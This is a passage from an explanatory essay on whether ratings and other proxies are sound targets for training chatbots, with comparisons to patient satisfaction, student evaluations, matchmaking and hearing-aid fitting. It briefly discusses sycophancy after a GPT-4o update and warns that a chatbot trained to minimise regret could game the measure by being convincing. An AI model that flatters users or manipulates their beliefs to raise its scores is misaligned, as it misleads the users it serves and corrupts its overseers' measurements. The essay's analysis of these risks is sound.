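Therapy chatbots pass the test of having a measurable target, and the two trials offer promising but short-term evidence on later outcomes. Symptom scores are a reasonable signal when patients have no reason to distort their answers, but they omit parts of life such as work and marriage. No trial here has tested how hard a developer could optimise these scores, or whether training a chatbot on them would change how patients answer. For now, the evidence supports using symptom scores to evaluate therapy chatbots. Retention and session ratings are no better suited to training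 therapy chatbots than to training companion chatbots.

### A mode optimised for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose an alternative for people who bring personal problems to a general-purpose chatbot. Every provider would offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, and keep the ordinary mode for everything else. Users could also pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

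Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a perfectly good answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation, and a system that scores one reply at a time will never penalise it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that could:

- Raters or models could score each reply for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. This is cheap, but researchers would still have to confirm that the habits lead to better outcomes.
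- A model could learn to predict from a partial conversation how things will eventually turn out, and reward the chatbot as the prediction improves.
- Developers could compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, and prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. This is the most expensive, because someone has to collect the outcomes.

The second signal has a neat mathematical property. Let $r_t$ be the reward at turn $t$, which may be zero until the follow-up months later, and let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the predicted outcome given the conversation so far. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward with

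$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If developers set $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the conversation, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot gets feedback at every turn, but the behaviour with the highest total reward stays the same. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this helps identify which turns contributed to the long-term outcome but does nothing to ensure that the outcome was the right one to choose.

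An obvious objection is that the mode swaps one proxy for another. A regret survey is still a questionnaire, and a model that predicts its results is still a reward model, though with a longer horizon. Anderson and colleagues consider a related complaint, that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. They reply that developers already optimise proxies such as engagement, which also shape people's lives and are not audited by anyone. They ask for a small amount of data from consenting users, to be used first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated it.

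The reply is a good argument for measuring outcomes but a weaker one for training on them. Regret is a risky objective because, in the Claude data, most users who had adopted false beliefs didn't regret it. A chatbot trained to minimise regret could score very well by being convincing. A developer would need to combine regret with a measure that the user's opinion can't change, such as how much they owe or whether the brother says they have spoken. The developer would also need to keep another outcome out of training to use as an independent check.

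Critics could also call the mode paternalistic, because somebody at the company must decide what counts as a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and can leave at any time. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people, and they want auditors to examine those choices. Sharma and colleagues take the stricter view that people must discover their own values, and that a system which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, however well meant. They make an exception for people in acute crisis. A coach that asks "What would you want to have done in a year's time?" satisfies both views, but one that announces who was right in the quarrel may not.

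If users are free to leave coach mode, someone who switches it on because she wants frankness can switch it off as soon as the chatbot is frank with her. A chatbot could delay changes of mode until the next day, as the app in the study of phone limits did. But this would make the choice harder to reverse, and Anderson and colleagues rely on reversibility to answer the charge of paternalism. The delay seems acceptable for a coach, provided that users can always close the app and get help in an emergency.

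Not everyone will want such a mode. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates and found that many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one than with a coach. Users who opt in may already be the most willing to hear criticism, so a provider should test the mode by randomly giving half the volunteers access first.

An easier option is to instruct the existing model to be frank, without retraining it. Anderson and colleagues argue that such instructions would keep conflicting with the behavior that training rewarded. The experiments with models trained on simulated users support this argument, because asking those models to be honest did not undo the effects of the training.

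### What developers measure and publish

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Anthropic released the disempowerment figures for Claude and the prompts its classifiers used, so other companies could measure their own chatbots the same way.

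These figures describe conversations, except for those from the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, which followed people and measured their loneliness. Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that platforms still rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what someone did or solved the problem they came with. They want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update.

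Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to publish how they respond to users who mention suicide. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. A high number could mean that the chatbot recognises people in danger or that it attracts more of them, and operators need not report what happened to the people they referred.

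## Applying the tests to medicine, teaching and matchmaking

Hospitals and universities collected ratings long before chatbot developers did and can often find out what later happened to the people who gave them.

### Patient satisfaction and survival

American health plans use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and help set their pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined whether more satisfied patients have better outcomes, using a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The table compares the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, after adjusting for income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

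| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter, compared with least satisfied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit the next year | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission the next year | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending the next year | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Risk of death over 3.9 years on average | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

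One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary scans and drugs, which expose the patients to side effects. Fenton and colleagues cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain.

Confounding could explain this result, since very sick people may get more attention from their doctors, rate them highly for it, and die sooner anyway. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) suggested several such reasons why the result might be spurious. But the most satisfied patients in the survey reported better health than the others, and when Fenton and colleagues left out the sickest people, the difference in the risk of death grew from 26% to 44%.

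A larger follow-up made the result harder to interpret. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) studied 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within two years. After they adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, satisfaction had no clear association with death. When they also adjusted for self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. Adjusting further for illness and use of care hardly changed this, and the association appeared only in women.

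Jerant and colleagues conclude that the original study adjusted enough for illness, but the adjustment itself may have created the association. Suppose two women both describe their health as "good", but one of them rates everything generously. She is probably sicker than the other, and she will also give her doctor a higher score. Comparing people who report the same health would then make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect.

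*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) also gives reasons for doubt. In the data from the original study, satisfaction was associated only with deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was associated with mortality, as we would expect if doctors spend longer with people who are seriously ill. More than half of patients moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year.

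A better test uses one group of patients to measure the care and another to rate it. Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, did this for 100,743 primary care practitioners. They used insurance claims to measure how much low-value care each practitioner's patients received, meaning care of little benefit, such as prostate cancer screening for men over 75 or scans for ordinary back pain. They compared this with ratings from a separate, much smaller sample of the same practitioners' patients. If low-value care raised ratings, practitioners whose patients received the most of it should have scored higher. The study divided practitioners into ten groups by how much of this care their patients received, and on nearly every question the groups' average scores differed by less than 0.06 points out of 10. The exception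 was waiting times, which patients rated worse where low-value care was most common.

Hospital data also suggest that satisfaction and quality tend to go together. Doyle, Graves and Gruber (2017), in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, compared similar patients who tended to go to different hospitals because different ambulance companies picked them up. They estimated that a two-standard-deviation improvement in a composite quality score cuts readmissions and deaths by roughly 15%. According to The Incidental Economist's *Finding the signal in the noise of hospital quality metrics*, the study also tested satisfaction scores, and Doyle was optimistic about them, among other measures. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared patients' ratings with independent safety grades at 1,390 American hospitals.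 The average rating fell from 3.3 out of 5 at hospitals graded A to 2.2 at those graded D, though these averages can't show whether the patients who gave high ratings got the safer care.

Patient satisfaction therefore seems to be a useful sign of quality in today's hospitals, and the evidence that it increases deaths is weak. This does not show that satisfaction is a safe training target, because most of these studies compare ordinary doctors and hospitals, and none tests a system that has learned from millions of ratings which reply pleases a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold. Jerant and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which patients were less satisfied when doctors refused their requests, and recommend weaker financial incentives based on satisfaction. A medical chatbot's developer would have more reason for caution, because a model in training can learn the link between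 granting requests and satisfaction faster than a doctor would.

### When cost stood in for illness

Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and support from specialist nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were considerably healthier. The algorithm based these scores on predicted costs of care, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

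At one large hospital, Black patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the programme had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm already predicted cost well for both groups, so predicting it more accurately would not have solved this. The team instead trained versions on different labels, which are the outcomes a model learns to predict. When they replaced cost with the number of active chronic conditions, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They and the manufacturer also used a national dataset to test a label that combined health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than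 White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Cost was inherently a poor proxy for need, since even a perfect prediction of it would have been unfair. But this use could be repaired, because the hospital already had data on patients' health and researchers could check the scores against blood pressure readings and other signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm also only ranked patients, so it was unlikely to distort the measure further.

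The repair was incomplete because a record of diagnoses also depends on access to care. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) describes a study that looked for early signs of stroke in medical records. The best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which mostly identified people who used a lot of health care. Someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded illnesses. A health system could estimate how much illness its records miss by examining a random sample of people, including those who seldom visit a doctor.

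### Student evaluations and later courses

Universities often use students' ratings to decide which lecturers to promote. These ratings are usually hard to check because students choose their own lecturers and each lecturer sets a different exam. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses data on 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, where the introductory calculus course avoids both problems. The academy assigned students to professors at random. All calculus students took the same exam, and each professor marked one question for everyone. Students then had to take more advanced courses in mathematics, science and engineering, whatever subject they planned to specialise in.

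Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get better student evaluations, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the students of professors with better evaluations tended to do worse in later courses, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor who ranked last by results in later courses ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh by results in the first course. Senior professors' students did worse in the first course than junior lecturers' students, but better in later courses.

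Carrell and West can only speculate about why. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so some may have drilled their students on likely questions while others spent longer on the underlying ideas. Drilling would produce good marks and grateful students, but give those students less knowledge to build on.

These correlations probably make the conflict look stronger than it is. The rank correlation between professors' effects on the first course and on later ones was −0.68, but those rankings come from noisy estimates for individual professors. The statistical model's estimates of the underlying variation imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and Carrell and West could not distinguish the relationship from zero. The effects are also small, since a professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their marks there by about 0.05 standard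 deviations. It is safer to conclude that student ratings do not predict lasting learning and may be negatively related to it.

Results in later courses work well as an outside measure here. The academy assigns students to professors at random in the first course, which makes the groups comparable. It assigns them at random again in later courses, so professors who teach both can't arrange to teach their own former students. The later courses are also compulsory, so weak students stay in the results. At a university where students can drop mathematics, a bad calculus teacher might look good because only the keenest students went on to the next course.

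Later exams still don't measure whether a student comes to enjoy mathematics, neglects her history essays to keep up with it, or can use it ten years later. They could also stop being a good measure if professors' pay depended on them. Carrell and West cite a proposal to write new questions for every exam, which would at least prevent teachers from coaching students on old ones.

### Felt learning and practice with a chatbot

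In a 2019 study, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard tested whether students can tell how much they have learned from a physics class. They randomly divided students in introductory physics into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked through the same problems in small teams before the instructor explained them. The groups swapped formats for the next class, which covered a different topic. After each class, students took a short test and said how much they felt they had learned.

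Students scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but they rated their own learning about 0.56 standard deviations lower. A clear lecture makes a subject seem easy, while struggling with a problem reminds students of what they don't know. If a developer trained a tutoring chatbot on students' answers to "How much did you learn?", it would probably learn to lecture. The students' misjudgment isn't inevitable, though. When an instructor explained the research at the start of a course, most students said it made them view active classes more favourably.

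Performance during practice can mislead too. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey mathematics practice and then an exam without help. They randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual materials, a chatbot like ChatGPT, or a tutoring version that had teachers' notes and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

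| Practice | Score during practice, compared with usual materials | Score on the exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A developer who judged the chatbots by correct answers during practice would have considered both successful. Students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem either.

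Chatbots may still be able to teach despite these results, which came from 2023 models. In a 2025 trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger gains than an active-learning class, in less time. They tested students straight afterwards, however, so the trial doesn't show how much the students remembered months later.

For teaching, the remedy is to change the proxy. A company could choose between versions of a tutor by how well students do on exams they take without help several weeks after the tutoring, with questions that neither the tutor nor its developers have seen. It should also record how many students give up, and keep another measure, such as results in the next course, out of training. Optimising for delayed exam results would be slow, but schools already set such exams.

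### Attraction between two particular people

After two people meet, a matchmaking service can ask whether they liked each other. But to be useful, it has to predict their answers before deciding whether to introduce them.

Psychologists divide one person's attraction to another into separate parts. If $y_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ desires person $j$, they write

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + p_j + r_{ij}.$$

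Here $\mu$ is the average, $a_i$ is how readily person $i$ is attracted to people in general, and $p_j$ is how attractive people in general find person $j$. $r_{ij}$ is the attraction specific to that pair, beyond what the other terms explain. A service that promises compatibility claims to predict $r_{ij}$.

In 2017, Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested whether questionnaires completed before two people met could predict their attraction to each other. About 350 students answered questions covering more than 100 measures of their traits and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute speed dates. The team analysed the answers with random forests, a machine-learning method that can find combinations of traits that matter only together. The models predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how readily people desired others and 7% to 27% of the variation in how desirable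 others found them, but none of the variation in attraction specific to a pair.

If a model trained on such data predicts that $r_{ij}$ is zero for every pair, its ranking of candidates depends only on $p_j$, so a service using it would recommend the same people to everyone. A few popular users would receive far more messages than they could answer. Searching 10,000 people instead of 100 would not make the service any better at finding someone who suits a particular user.

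Later work has qualified this result more than it has overturned it:

- In 2020 Joel and many co-authors combined data on 11,196 couples. People's views of their relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in how satisfied they were at the time. But those views exist only once there is a relationship, and no variables reliably predicted whose satisfaction would rise or fall.
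- Eastwick and colleagues later followed 208 single people and their 1,065 potential partners over seven months. They found only modest support for the idea that certain kinds of people are drawn to certain others, and none for the idea that people fall for those who match their stated ideals.
- In 2025 a study of 10,358 people in 43 countries did find that people rated partners who matched their ideals more highly. After the researchers accounted for qualities that nearly everyone wants, the standardised effect was about 0.11.

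The last result is the strongest challenge, since it suggests that preferences contain some information about a particular match. But many participants were rating someone they were already with, so the effect may not carry over to strangers. Even if it does, with a correlation of 0.11, choosing the candidate who best fits the preferences out of 100 would raise the expected quality of the match by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

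Besides questionnaires, dating apps have photographs, messages and records of whom people accept or reject, none of which the speed-dating experiment tested. These data may predict whom a user will message, but a message doesn't establish mutual attraction, let alone a good relationship. Before claiming to predict either, an app's developers should make some introductions at random and others using its predictions, then compare what the couples report after several dates.

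### Why later lives are hard to predict

Matchmaking is an unusually clear case of a wider difficulty in predicting how people's lives will turn out. In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families were doing when the children were 15. They had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

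Ian Lundberg and colleagues investigated the reasons in 2024 by interviewing 40 of the families. Some important events, such as a death, happened after the last survey the teams could use, which was done when the children were nine. Others had already happened, but the survey didn't cover them or recorded them too crudely. The teams may also have had too few families to learn how so many circumstances combine. Better surveys and larger samples could fix the last two problems, but they couldn't capture events that happened later.

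Some outcomes are easier to predict. Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model on detailed Danish records of health, work and income that predicted deaths within four years clearly better than earlier methods. This is a reason to test how well each outcome can be predicted from the available data, rather than assume that all of life is unpredictable.

Here developers can't build a useful score in the first place. This is a separate reason to call a use unsuited, because a proxy usually fails when a system raises the score without helping anyone. If a model explains none of the variation in the target, selecting for high predictions gains nothing, and training may instead exploit the model's errors. Under the earlier proposal to reward a chatbot whenever a conversation's predicted outcome improves, the feedback on any one reply would be very noisy if the model explained 5% of the variation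 in how users' lives turned out.

A company can measure average effects even when it can't predict what will happen to each person. Nobody could have predicted which heart patients would die in the arrhythmia trial, but the trial still showed that the drugs were killing people. A randomised trial could likewise show the advice company that one version of its chatbot reduces debt. The company could then choose between finished versions, but it still couldn't score each reply by its effect on one person's future.

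### Fitting a hearing aid by ear

Hearing aids must amplify some frequencies more than others, depending on the wearer's hearing loss. An audiologist usually starts from a formula that converts the results of a hearing test into a recommended setting, then makes adjustments. In another method, the wearer hears the same sound with two settings and says which is better, and the answer is used to choose the next pair.

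An app that the manufacturer Widex released in 2018 works this way. It has 13 levels each for bass, middle and treble, which makes $13^3 = 2{,}197$ settings and about 2.4 million possible pairs. A model predicts how much the wearer will like settings she hasn't tried and picks informative comparisons, so she needs to make only about 20. This is much like training a reward model, except that the app's model learns from one person and serves only her.

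Hearing aid tuning has several advantages over an advice chatbot as a use of preference learning. The wearer hears the difference immediately, she is the one it affects, and she can change the setting back if it sounds wrong in a restaurant. Audiologists can also test a setting independently of her stated preference, by playing sentences against background noise and counting how many words she repeats correctly.

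In two trials, people who fitted their own hearing aids did about as well as people whose aids were fitted by audiologists. Andrew Sabin and colleagues (2020) studied 75 adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. One group adjusted the sound by ear with two simple controls, and audiologists fitted the other group's aids. After about a month of everyday use, the groups had similar scores for understanding speech in noise and reported similar benefits. Karina De Sousa and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 68 adults to fit their own aids using an app or have an audiologist do it. They found no clinically meaningful difference after six weeks in speech understanding or reported benefit.

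Both trials were small and involved companies that made the devices. They tested self-fitting in general, and neither used a series of paired comparisons to choose the settings. They therefore support letting wearers judge the sound for themselves, but support the comparison method only indirectly.

The hearing-aid settings people prefer are not always the ones that help them most. Todd Ricketts and Benjamin Hornsby found in 2005 that listeners strongly preferred a noise-reduction feature that didn't help them recognise speech. New wearers also tend to choose less amplification than experienced ones, and high frequencies can sound harsh to them at first, even though those frequencies carry consonants such as "s" and "f". But when Peggy Nelson and colleagues (2018) let people adjust the sound themselves, on average they understood speech as well as they did with the settings the formula recommended,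 even though their choices varied widely and often differed from those settings.

The starting point can also influence the person judging. In 2008 Gus Mueller and colleagues gave 22 people hearing aids that learned from their adjustments. Each person started once with the volume above the recommended level and once below it. They ended up with a louder setting after the louder start, partly because they had got used to the higher volume.

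Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure of success here too. In a 2017 trial by Larry Humes and colleagues, 36% of people who had unknowingly worn hearing aids with no useful amplification wanted to keep them. A manufacturer should therefore retest wearers' understanding of speech after a month. It should also start some comparisons from a different setting and cap the volume, since hearing damage is permanent. With those safeguards, fitting by comparison passes the checks for adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. It wouldn't pass for a small child, who can't make the comparisons, or for someone with sudden hearing loss, who needs a doctor first.

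### The cases on each check

In the table, "student judgements" covers both course evaluations and felt learning, and "predicted attraction" means predictions from questionnaires before two people meet.

| Check | Patient satisfaction | Cost as a proxy for need | Student judgements | Predicted attraction | Hearing-aid comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the target separately? | Yes, by deaths and readmissions | Yes, by clinical measurements | Partly, by later exams without help | Only after people meet | Yes, by speech tests in noise |
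| Does the signal reveal it? | Partly | Not for people with poor access to care | No, and it can point the wrong way | Barely, if at all | Mostly |
| What does the proxy omit? | Harm that patients can't see | Untreated illness | Lasting knowledge | What happens between two people | Clarity, where it conflicts with comfort |
| How hard may developers optimise it? | Unknown | Not at all for ranking need; use a health label | No safe level shown | More selection gains almost nothing | About 20 comparisons, with a volume limit |
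| Can the system influence its judges? | Yes, by changing what patients expect | Hardly, since it only ranks patients | Yes, by making a subject seem easy | Untested | Somewhat, through the starting setting |
| What do later outcomes show? | Better hospitals tend to score higher, but nobody has tested training on ratings | A new label cut the measured bias by 84% | Ratings and felt learning can rise while learning falls | No reliable gain for particular pairs | Self-fitting matched audiologists in small trials |
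| Verdict | One measure among several | Repairable with a different label | Replace with delayed exams | Unsuited with these data | Passes for adults with mild to moderate loss |
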